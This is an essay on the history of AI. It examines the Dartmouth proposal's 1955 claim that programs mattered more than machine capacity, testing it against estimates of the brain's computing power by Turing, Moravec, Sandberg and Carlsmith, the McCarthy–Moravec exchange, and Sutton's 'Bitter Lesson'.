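# The Dartmouth proposal's 1955 claim that programs, not machine capacity, were the main obstacle to AI

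## What the proposal said about computers and programs

Artificial intelligence, the attempt to make machines do what would count as intelligent in a person, took its name from a grant application dated 31 August 1955. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support ten people for two months at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, in the summer of 1956. The application had four authors. John McCarthy, who thought of the project and named it, was an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth. Marvin Minsky, a Junior Fellow at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets. Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM, and Claude Shannon, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had developed the statistical theory of information.

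The four researchers started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can, in principle, be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They listed seven topics: the computer itself; how to program a computer to use a language; how to arrange "neuron nets", networks of hypothetical nerve cells, so that they form concepts (the approach that succeeded decades later); how to measure the size of a calculation; self-improvement; abstraction; and the role of randomness in creative thought.

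### The claim and its wording

The proposal's entry on computers is two sentences long. The first states that if a machine can do a job, then a programmer can program an "automatic calculator" (a computer) to simulate that machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing had already laid out the reasoning in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which argued that a digital computer can mimic any machine that moves in steps between distinct states, provided it has enough storage, enough speed and the right program. If intelligence has an exact description, as the proposal conjectured, it follows that some program for it exists. The argument does not establish how large or fast a computer that program would need.

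The Dartmouth proposal says that the speeds and memories of computers of the time "may be insufficient" to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. However, it denies that a lack of machine capacity is "the major obstacle" and instead blames "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have." Machine capacity here means speed and memory.

The authors accepted that computers might lack the necessary speed and memory, but they considered the lack of good programs the bigger obstacle. "What we have" refers to the computers of 1955, and the authors thought nobody yet knew how to write programs that made full use of them.

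The entry contains no argument for ranking programs above machine capacity as the main obstacle. The nearest thing to an argument comes under the fourth topic, the size of a calculation, where McCarthy and colleagues consider problems for which a machine can test whether a proposed answer is right. They dismiss trying every possible answer in turn as inefficient. McCarthy (1989) recalled in *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* that he had been thinking about this since a summer job with Shannon in 1952. In his individual research plan, attached to the proposal, Rochester makes the same point about trying things at random, because there are usually too many courses of action and only a tiny fraction of them are any good.

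Arithmetic shows why this would lead someone to blame programs. A problem whose answer consists of 60 yes-or-no choices has 2^60 possible answers, about a billion billion. IBM's 1953 press release, reprinted in part in History of Information's *IBM Installs its First Stored Program Electronic Computer, the 701*, gave that computer's average speed on a typical problem as 14,000 operations a second. Even if checking each answer took only one operation, which is a generous assumption, the search would take about 2.6 million years. A machine a thousand times as fast would still need 2,600 years. Since 2^10 is 1,024, the thousandfold gain in speed allows only about ten more yes-or-no choices in the same time. A program that could rule out most of the answers without checking them would help far more.

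The two obstacles are hard to rank, though, because how much capacity a task needs depends on the program that does it. Nobody in 1955 could say whether the machines were too small for a given mental task without some idea of the program. The proposal's wording, that capacity "may be insufficient", was about as strong a claim as anyone could responsibly make.

Rochester's plan also describes an experiment in which his group simulated nets of neurons on IBM's computer, partly to see whether the right sort of randomness would produce originality. It did not, and Rochester attributed the failure to "too many unknown links between the activity of neurons and problem solving". He did not mention the size of the machine. This is one researcher's explanation of one failure, and a larger net might have behaved differently, but it is the only place in the proposal where an author reports running something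 brain-like on a computer and says what went wrong.

The $13,500 budget covered salaries, travel, rent and secretarial help and had no line for computer time, which also fits the claim. This is weak evidence, since IBM was a participant and had its own computers.

### The machines of 1955

Two of the authors, Rochester and McCarthy, had worked directly with computers. Rochester had shared responsibility with another engineer for designing the IBM 701, the company's first electronic computer. According to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy met Rochester through IBM's plan to provide a newer machine, the 704, for MIT and other New England colleges to share with the company. Rochester then hired him for the summer of 1955. McCarthy learned to program another model, the 702, at IBM's laboratory in Poughkeepsie and, by his own account, turned from mathematical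 theories of the brain to writing intelligent programs. The proposal dates from the end of that summer.

The best single source for what these computers could do is *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems* (Weik, 1955), a report for the US Army that used questionnaires to describe 84 American machines. Weik warned that each entry probably contained at least one error, but IBM's own history of the series supports the survey's speed for the 701. Weik gives 60 millionths of a second for an addition with the cathode-ray-tube memory, or nearly 17,000 additions a second, and IBM gives "more than 16,000". The figure for the 702, a business machine, is less reliable because IBM takes it from a *Time* article. For the 704, Weik lists 12 millionths of a second for an addition and another 12 to reach a number in memory, or about 40,000 additions a second.

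| Machine | Speed | Fast memory |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 701 | over 16,000 additions a second | 2,048 or 4,096 words |
| IBM 702 | about 7,200 operations a second | 10,000 letters or digits |
| IBM 704 | about 40,000 additions a second | 8,192 words, with provision for 32,768 |

A word is the block of digits that a computer handles at one time. On the 701 and 704 it was 36 binary digits (bits) long. All three models also had magnetic drums and tapes, which held more but were much slower.

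Users apparently did not find this cramped for the work they were doing. According to *Modern Large Scale Computer System Design* (Bauer, 1956), most large scientific installations were "happy with 4 to 8,000 words" of fast storage. But they did numerical work in ballistics, aerodynamics and statistics, so their satisfaction doesn't show what a program for language or abstraction would need.

### Turing's estimate

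Turing had ranked the two obstacles in much the same way five years earlier, and had given numerical estimates. His paper proposes the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing wrote that the problem of making a computer play it well "is mainly one of programming". He thought engineering would have to advance too, but that the advances would probably be adequate.

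Turing cited estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranging from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He leaned towards the low end and supposed that higher thinking used only a very small fraction of the capacity. He wrote that he would be surprised if playing the imitation game satisfactorily took more than 10^9 (a billion) bits, half his figure for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

The 704 makes a fair comparison, as the largest of the three IBM machines. IBM (1954), in the manual for it, lists memories of up to 32,768 words of 36 bits. The sums are short:

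- 8,192 words × 36 bits = 294,912 bits, and a billion is about 3,400 times that.
- 32,768 words × 36 bits = 1,179,648 bits, and a billion is about 850 times that.

By Turing's figure, the 704's fast memory was too small by a factor of several hundred to several thousand. Tape narrowed the gap a great deal, since ten tapes of 900,000 words each held 324 million bits, about a third of what Turing wanted. But at the speed given in Weik's survey, reading one whole tape took six minutes, so a program that had to search ten tapes for each remark would reply too slowly for normal conversation.

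Turing thought that machines probably needed no increase in speed, because the computer parts corresponding to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells. But he compared one component with one cell, without accounting for how many cells the brain has at work at once, while computers of the day mostly carried out instructions one after another. McCarthy and his co-authors were more careful, saying that both speed and memory might be insufficient.

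McCarthy denied taking the idea from Turing. He said that Turing's paper had appeared in a philosophy journal and was not well known until it was reprinted in 1956, so he "had to come to the idea independently". If his memory was right, the proposal's ranking and Turing's were separate judgements, at least on McCarthy's part.

### Three statements that are easy to confuse

Later writers have used the 1955 claim to support, or to ridicule, several different positions. Three of them need to be kept apart:

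(a) The machines of the day could have run a program of human-level intelligence, had anyone known how to write it.

(b) In 1955, better programs would have helped more than bigger machines.

(c) Over the following decades, progress would come mainly from better programs.

The Dartmouth proposal asserts that better programs would advance AI more than greater machine capacity would. Strictly, it ranks the obstacles and does not compare the benefits of removing them. But "major obstacle" is hard to read any other way, and a plan to gather ten people for a summer of thinking makes sense only if the field lacked thinking most.

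The proposal leaves open whether existing machines were adequate by saying that they "may be insufficient", so showing that a 704 was hopelessly small does not refute anything in it. McCarthy, who went on defending the importance of programs for decades, said in 1989 that Turing had died "before computers were good enough to do much in the way of AI". Turing died in 1954, the year before the proposal, so McCarthy clearly did not think the hardware of the time was ample.

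The proposal also makes no forecast about the decades to come. Its one prediction was that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in a single summer, a hope McCarthy called "very much over optimistic" in the oral history. That prediction was wrong about how soon the programs would arrive, but the error doesn't undermine the claim that programs were a bigger obstacle than machine capacity, because it means the programs were even harder to write than expected.

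One of these statements could also be true while another is false. If programmers in 1955 had a great deal of unused machine capacity but learned to use it up within a few years, they would then have had to wait for each new generation of machines, making (b) true and (c) false. If a human-level program small enough for a 704 exists but finding it takes an enormous amount of calculation, (a) would be true, yet nobody using a 704 could have found the program.

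### Running compute and training compute

That last case depends on a distinction the proposal does not draw, between running compute and training compute. Compute is the amount of calculation a task takes, counted in operations. Running compute is the amount needed to use a finished program, and training compute is the amount needed to produce one by having a machine learn it from data.

In 1955 people mostly wrote programs by hand, which took human labour and rather little machine time. Turing reckoned that he could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job. That comes to about 1.1 billion digits (1,000 × 365 × 60 × 50), roughly his estimate of the storage needed, so he was imagining people filling the entire memory by hand. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable," he added. He suggested writing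 a much simpler program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, which divided the problem into "the child programme and the education process".

Turing's assumptions show roughly how far the two kinds of compute can differ. He supposed that educating the child program would take about as much work as educating a human child. If that means twenty years, and the child program needs the same speed as the adult program, then a computer just fast enough to run the adult program at the pace of a conversation would take twenty years to produce one adult. To do it in a month, the experimenter would need a machine 240 times as fast. Turing also did not expect the first child program to be a good one. The experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another, and each failure would add to the computation needed.

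The Dartmouth proposal treated "inability to write programs" and "lack of machine capacity" as two separate shortages. They are separate if people can write an intelligent program by hand. But if the only workable way to get such a program is to train it, then part of what stops anyone from producing the program is the lack of a machine powerful enough to train it. The proposal did cover learning, with neuron nets and self-improvement among its seven topics, but it did not consider how many operations learning would require.

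Evidence about the compute needed to run a program therefore does not necessarily settle how much is needed to produce it, or vice versa. An estimate that a mind could run on a modest computer would support (a), but would not show that anyone could have produced the program on one. Conversely, a system that took a vast calculation to train may need comparatively little compute to run.

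## Estimates of the computing power a mind needs

The Dartmouth proposal left open whether the computers of 1955 fell short of the brain, and by how much. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who studied under McCarthy at Stanford, spent years trying to estimate the gap. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he began in the early 1970s with programs that estimated depth by comparing images. The laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, was far too slow to do this in real time, so he reasoned that it must fall even further short of a whole nervous system.

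### Moravec's 1976 essay

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated how many PDP-10 computers it would take to match human eyesight. He counted simple operations applied to a whole image, such as subtracting from each pixel the average brightness around it, which brings out fine detail. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million pixels. He took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation, and assumed that it performs a thousand of them on each image. At ten images a second, that makes 10,000 operations a second, each on a million pixels.

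A carefully hand-written program on the PDP-10 took at least 10 seconds to do one operation on a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A million-pixel picture is sixteen times as large and would take 160 seconds. Human vision therefore equalled 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million PDP-10s. Because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, Moravec took off "an order of magnitude" and rounded the result to 100,000 machines.

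The thousand layers are the least certain part of Moravec's estimate. Physiologists had studied the nerve cells near the retina in some detail, and he assumed that the rest of the visual system computes just as intensively. If the deeper layers compute less, the estimate falls in proportion.

Moravec's other calculation was based on switching instead of vision. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to change between firing and not firing once a millisecond, which gives 40 × 10^12 bits a second. For the PDP-10, he counted 2^5 instructions, 2^4 registers and 2^18 memory locations that it could select from each microsecond. Specifying one combination takes 27 bits, which gives 27 million bits a second. He cut this to 8.5 million because many sequences of instructions lead to the same result. By these figures, the brain is 1.5 to 4.7 million times as powerful as the PDP-10,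 depending on which figure is used for the computer. Moravec called the ratio "about a million".

The two results measure different things, although they appear to confirm each other. One is an estimate of the useful work done on images in vision alone, while the other includes every change of state in the whole brain, useful or not. Moravec also acknowledged that much of the switching gap arose because the PDP-10 was a general-purpose machine. Rewiring its components for each task would make it far more powerful but take a great deal of design time.

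He concluded the opposite of the 1955 claim. He wrote that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that researchers were wasting their effort looking for methods that needed less computing power and might not exist. He compared this to designing a perfect aeroplane from first principles before anyone had an engine powerful enough to get a bad one off the ground.

### The 1998 figure and the IBM 704

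Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started again from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It was the one piece of the brain whose job he thought he could match with a working program. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection. The rest is multiplication:

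- 100 instructions × 1 million detections × 10 a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, for the brain's greater size = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

He estimated memory separately, at one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. That is 100 million megabytes.

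The speed given for the 704 in BRL's *IBM 704* (1961), an entry in a US Army survey, works out to about 0.042 MIPS. By Moravec's estimate, that was too slow to match the brain by a factor of about 2.4 billion, so the 704 would have needed 76 years to do one second of a brain's work. For the retina alone, the factor is 24,000. The largest fast memory available for a 704 held about 147,000 bytes, too small by a factor of nearly 700 million. Moravec gave the 704 a higher speed, "a good fraction of a MIPS", but even at half a MIPS it would have been too slow by a factor of 200 million.

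If the estimate is even roughly right, and if no program can match the brain with far less computation, no 704 could have run a human-level mind. The Dartmouth proposal did not claim that one could, but its phrase "may be insufficient" would then greatly understate the limits of the machines available. A shortage that large also makes it harder to call machine capacity the lesser obstacle, although a machine 2.4 billion times as fast would still have needed a program in 1955.

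Moravec's estimate also changed over time, and in his 2004 account he gave three successive figures. In the 1970s he counted switching operations and arrived at about 10^12 operations a second. In the mid-1980s he started from the retina instead and scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and arrived at 10^14. His figure for the retina itself stayed at a billion operations a second through the last change, so the tenfold increase came entirely from the new scaling method.

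Moravec offered Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an independent check. It examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each, so at chess it matched an ordinary computer running at roughly 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain could be one thirtieth efficient at chess. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a different guess would support a different estimate from the same match.

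### Objections to the retina as a yardstick

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Hanson, Sandberg and others put their objections to Moravec, who answered most of them within days. Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was a fair sample of the brain. The retina is highly optimised and repetitive, and it has to be flat to work, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more in the same space.

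Sandberg instead based his estimate on the cortex, grouping its neurons into about 10^8 columns of around 100 cells each. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links between columns. At 100 spikes (nerve impulses) a second per link, they carry 10^16 spikes a second in total. Allowing one instruction per spike gives 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Sandberg also objected to scaling by volume. He wrote that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so Moravec's total might be ten to a hundred times too small. This seems to be a slip, because a smaller multiplier gives a smaller total. Once corrected, the objection counts against Sandberg's own estimate.

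Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing program to compare it with. He thought the error could go either way. Evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into other tissue, because vision matters so much and the retina must be thin, or the need for transparency may have limited it. He defended using volume by arguing that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size. He did not think that counting switching events, as Sandberg did with spikes, was a useful way to measure computation, since "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". That reply is reasonable, but it also rules out his own neuron count of 1976.

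One advantage of the retina method is that it doesn't require knowing what happens inside each neuron. Paul Hughes suggested that structures inside neurons might raise the total at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that he had started from what the whole retina does. A 1,000-MIPS computer could produce similar results whatever goes on inside the retina's cells, unless the retina does something that nobody has noticed yet.

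Wlodzislaw Duch objected to using such estimates at all. Duch wrote that speed is "just one necessary condition" and that the proper structure of the machine is another. Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences its computers would make each second, Duch wrote, "and not much came out of it". Duch also listed problems that speed might not solve, including how to represent complex knowledge and how to give a machine common sense.

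Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a person's, while he estimated that computers fell short by a factor of a hundred million. The comparison is a good argument that scale is necessary, which Duch had already granted, but it gives no reason to think that scale is enough.

### Newer estimates

The most thorough attempt since then is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith counted in FLOP, arithmetic operations on decimal-style numbers, and relied mainly on what neurons do. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to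 100 FLOP for each arriving spike, to cover its effect on the receiving cell and some learning, which gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP a second was enough, and gave a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. He gave less weight to estimates based on the retina, partly for Sandberg's reason. The main support for higher estimates came from researchers who found that an artificial neural network trained to predict the output of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron needed seven layers. Carlsmith calculated that running such a network for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP a second, but he treated this as weak evidence because a smaller network might do the same job.

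The table compares these figures with an IBM 704. For Carlsmith's range, it uses the machine's slower floating-point addition, which took 84 millionths of a second, or about 12,000 additions a second.

| Estimate | Operations a second | Multiple of an IBM 704 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | 10^12 | 24 million |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10^13 | 240 million |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 2.4 billion |
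| Sandberg, 1998 | 10^16 | 240 billion |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^13 to 10^17 | 840 million to 8.4 trillion |

More recent work has not narrowed the range much. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 FLOP a second, describes the literature as spanning 10^15 to 10^17, and says the question "has no canonical answer". *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10^15. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same figure but raises it because the brain is unusually efficient. For the hardest tasks it assumes 10^24 FLOP a year, or about 3 × 10^16 a second, and this could be off by a factor of a hundred in either direction. Because two of the three estimates start from Carlsmith's, their agreement adds little evidence.

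Processing speed may also be the wrong measure. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now memory and the rate at which processors can exchange data.

None of these figures is a minimum. Carlsmith said that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way, so his figures are amounts that would probably be enough with the right software, "which may be very hard to create". By 2020, he noted, a chip costing around $10,000 could do about 10^14 FLOP a second, roughly Moravec's figure for a brain, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do 4 × 10^17. Nobody had a program that turned either into a human-level mind, which supports Duch's objection.

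All the estimates also concern the computing power needed to run a mind, and training can take far more. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that used about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took 10^19, a billion times as much, to train. Moravec anticipated this gap in 1998, when he expected factories to train robot programs on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computers inside the robots.

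### McCarthy's comments on the 1976 essay

McCarthy read his student's essay within weeks. His notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), survive in a computer file dated 29 May and begin, "In general, I doubt the conclusions of this paper." He saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time could produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He wrote that present computers, "well enough programmed", could achieve human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision".

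He then conceded that Moravec's millionfold increase in processing power might well be part of the shortest path to artificial intelligence.

Several of the other notes concern Moravec's opening chapter on animal intelligence. McCarthy called it fallacious to argue for neural nets on the ground that animals have them, because evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer can. He added that he might have misunderstood the point. He wanted evidence that squid use their light displays to communicate, and he found the idea of a battle of wits between squid and sperm whales "far out". He disagreed with Moravec about humans, whom he thought probably are the most individually intelligent animals today. He also noted that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years on very simple organisms.

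McCarthy shared the essay's general optimism, but he called the statement about known brute-force solutions "simply false" and used Moravec's figures to argue against it. Processing one million-pixel image with a thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the newer KL-10, the job would take 32,000 seconds, or just under nine hours. If anyone knew a brute-force method for vision, they could therefore run it slowly on one picture and show that it worked.

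This is McCarthy's best argument, and it can be made stronger. Moravec allowed a factor of 16 for skipping unnecessary operations. McCarthy complained that this was too small, but even that factor reduces the 44 hours to under three. Using a 256-by-256 picture would cut the time by another factor of 16, to about ten minutes. A computer too slow to let a robot see in real time can still be used to demonstrate a method on a still picture, so the obstacle in 1976 was the lack of a method.

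Limited storage is a partial excuse. Moravec had said that a million-pixel image would take 160 seconds "if storage constraints permitted it", and by his figures the PDP-10's memory held 9.4 million bits, or about nine per pixel with no room left for the program. Researchers could still have used a smaller picture.

Moravec's better defence is that somebody has to find the method first. He wrote in the essay that more power would let researchers compare competing schemes by experiment, and that the results would suggest improvements. At 44 hours an image, a PDP-10 running continuously can process about 200 images a year. A researcher testing each scheme on a hundred images could therefore test two schemes a year. In practice the number would be lower, since Moravec estimated that sharing the machine left each user about a tenth of its power. A computer a million times as fast could test a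 scheme in 16 seconds. Smaller pictures would also speed up testing on the PDP-10, but a researcher could still try far fewer schemes than on the faster computer.

He returned to this point in his 1998 exchange with Hanson, writing that progress depends partly on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He was encouraged by evolution, which he estimated had produced natural intelligence in no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, including failures.

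McCarthy was right that nobody had a brute-force solution to vision that only needed a faster machine. But his argument does not answer the claim that slow machines delay the discovery of good programs, and his remark about the shortest path suggests that he knew this. This is important for the 1955 claim because some of the "inability to write programs" may have come from a lack of machines to test them on. Testing would have been even harder on a 704, which ran at about a twenty-fourth of the PDP-10's speed. It would have needed some 44 days for each full image, and its largest fast memory could hold only about one bit per pixel.

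McCarthy did not change his mind as computers improved. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he held that whenever computers need a great deal of computation to do as well as people, their designers have not understood the mental mechanisms that would make the task easy. On this view, Deep Blue needed 3 million MIPS because chess programmers lacked that understanding, whereas Moravec took the figure as a clue to the power of Kasparov's brain. Estimates like Moravec's or Carlsmith's cannot refute McCarthy, because they leave open whether a program that needs much less computation exists, and only writing such a program would prove him right.

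In the same article, McCarthy said he thought computers "of 30 years ago" were already fast enough to be intelligent and lacked only the right programs. Thirty years before 2007 is 1977, the time of the PDP-10 and of his argument with Moravec, and more than twenty years after the Dartmouth proposal. The PDP-10 was about 24 times as fast as a 704 and had eight times the 704's largest fast memory.

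## The historical record: what progress came from

When McCarthy and Moravec argued in 1976, both were guessing at what faster machines would do for AI. By 1998 Moravec had some evidence, because AI researchers had got faster machines. He argued that the field "marked time" between 1960 and 1990, when the power available to an AI program stayed near 1 MIPS while general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold.

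### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Computers became much cheaper during the standstill, but AI laboratories bought more of them instead of faster ones. In the 1960s, a machine with a good fraction of a MIPS cost a few million dollars. In the early 1980s, a 1-MIPS Vax cost $100,000. A few years later, a Sun-3 workstation of about the same speed cost $10,000, and by 1990 a comparable personal computer cost $1,000. There were also more research groups, so a typical program had no more computing power than before. After 1990, speeds rose to 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998.

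Moravec's most detailed evidence came from his own field, robot vision, where he matched each speed with what programs could do at it.

| Speed | What vision programs could do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or a white spot |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as in cruise missiles and early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | Follow roads |
| 1,000 MIPS | Sense the rough three-dimensional layout of a place |
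| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The programs that found objects in clutter took about an hour on 10-MIPS computers. A 10,000-MIPS computer would have taken about 3.6 seconds, but no robot had one. Researchers had found the method on a slow machine, as McCarthy said they could, and needed a fast one to make it useful.

Speech and text recognition also improved, and programs began to learn from examples. On 10-MIPS computers, programs that read printed text relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. In 1992, Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, which had learned from hundreds of hours of recorded speech and could recognise several thousand words from any English speaker. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with special circuitry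 that added another 100 MIPS.

The standstill in computing power that Moravec described was probably less complete at the start, since the PDP-10s of the 1970s were about 24 times as fast as the IBM 704. If AI made no progress during that increase, its performance did not always keep pace with its hardware.

In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec attributed the standstill mainly to money. He said that all the funding AI had received over decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer, and that most of the few in existence went to nuclear weapons laboratories and codebreakers. A minor reason, he said, was that McCarthy and others thought more power unnecessary and passed this attitude on to generations of students. If Moravec ranked these reasons correctly, the belief behind the 1955 claim did limited harm, since its critics could not have afforded much better machines either.

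A handful of AI laboratories received the Connection Machine CM-2, a computer with 4,096 small processors. Moravec spent a sabbatical at its maker in 1992 and tried half a dozen ways of adapting his robot-mapping program to it. He never got more than about 40 MIPS, as much as two of his desktop workstations, because the processors took too long to exchange data. He blamed the machine's design, but this was also an example of the problem described in the Dartmouth proposal, an inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machine.

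### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that Moravec's examples (chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition) came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought progress there was limited by computer speed. Those researchers chose problems where they thought progress was limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, faster computers might not have helped with those problems, and Moravec had drawn his evidence from the fields most likely to support him.

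Moravec replied that McCarthy and two other pioneers, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by imitating only conscious thought. He conceded that knowledge was a limit too, writing that most of what people know how to do is unconscious and needs trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations a second. Hanson asked whether better hardware would also speed up gathering that knowledge, and Moravec did not really answer. He said that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under current circumstances, and that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines.

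His 1998 article contains a better answer. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory, proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Theorem proving is abstract reasoning, the kind of work that McCarthy's side of the field preferred. EQP needed five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, so at 1 MIPS it would have needed 250 weeks, or nearly five years. A laboratory could have run the program for that long in the 1970s, but it is hard to imagine one giving up its shared PDP-10 for a search that might find nothing.

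Hanson also asked whose computer mattered, since if progress depended on the speed of each researcher's machine, funders could dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model in which 1,000 researchers reach human-level AI in year 20, when an ordinary computer has become a million times as fast. With 125 researchers and eight times the computing power for each, the machines are fast enough in year 17. With ten researchers, they are fast enough in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then. Hanson replied that the model still didn't specify how the rate of successful experiments depends on both the number of researchers and the speed of their machines, so nobody could work out the best mix of the two.

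### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he argued that the most successful methods by far in seventy years of AI research had been general ones that could make use of more computation, a broader conclusion than Moravec drew from much the same history.

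He traced this to the falling cost of computation. Computers don't improve much during a typical research project, so the quickest way to a better result is to build in what people already know about the task. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it overtakes the hand-built one. The built-in knowledge can then become a handicap, because it tends to complicate a program in ways that stop it from using the extra computation. The lesson is bitter because the general methods beat the approach researchers preferred.

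Sutton's four cases run as follows:

- **Chess.** Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 with massive search.
- **Go.** Researchers again put years into human knowledge of the game. Some twenty years after Deep Blue, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves did far better.
- **Speech.** In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Statistical methods that did much more computation won.
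- **Vision.** Programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by people gave way to neural networks, which learn what to look for.

The chess program Deep Blue relied on more human knowledge than Sutton suggests. According to Moravec, its team gave it a large database of openings and endgames and tuned its scoring of positions with the help of grandmasters. It was also fast enough to look an average of fourteen half-moves ahead.

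Sutton also chose cases in which a general method eventually won. A fair test would include projects that invested heavily in computing power but made little progress, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, which Duch had cited against Moravec.

Sutton concluded from the four cases that researchers should write programs that rely on search and learning, the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving as computation grows. A faster computer lets a chess program that searches look further ahead, but it may do little for one made of hand-written rules. Sutton could therefore accept the Dartmouth proposal's complaint about programs that fail to take full advantage of the machine, but he disagrees with McCarthy about the remedy. McCarthy wanted researchers to understand thinking well enough that a program would need little computation, whereas Sutton wants them to leave their understanding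 out of the program and let it make its own discoveries.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work. Image recognition relied on convolutional networks, whose designers build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Making a network learn this, he wrote, would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose each network's structure and training method, and they collect and label the examples. Brooks counted the labels as built-in knowledge too.

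Sutton had already allowed for convolution, so he and Brooks differ mainly over how much such design choices matter. Brooks is right that the human work did not disappear. But designing a network that can learn from a million pictures is a different job from writing rules to describe a cat, and the network's results improve with more pictures and faster machines. Brooks also objected that only very large companies could pay for the biggest training runs, which he considered unsustainable, but those companies have since paid for far bigger ones.

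### Neural networks before and after 2012

The Dartmouth proposal already listed "neuron nets" among its topics. A neural network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. What the network does depends on the weights, so making it useful means finding good ones. In 1955 nobody had an effective way to find them for a network with several layers.

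The method that eventually worked was backpropagation. Researchers devised forms of it in the 1970s, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. It then changes every weight slightly to reduce the error and moves to the next example. This improvement in programs came during Moravec's standstill. For years it worked well on small problems such as handwritten digits, while other methods did better on ordinary photographs.

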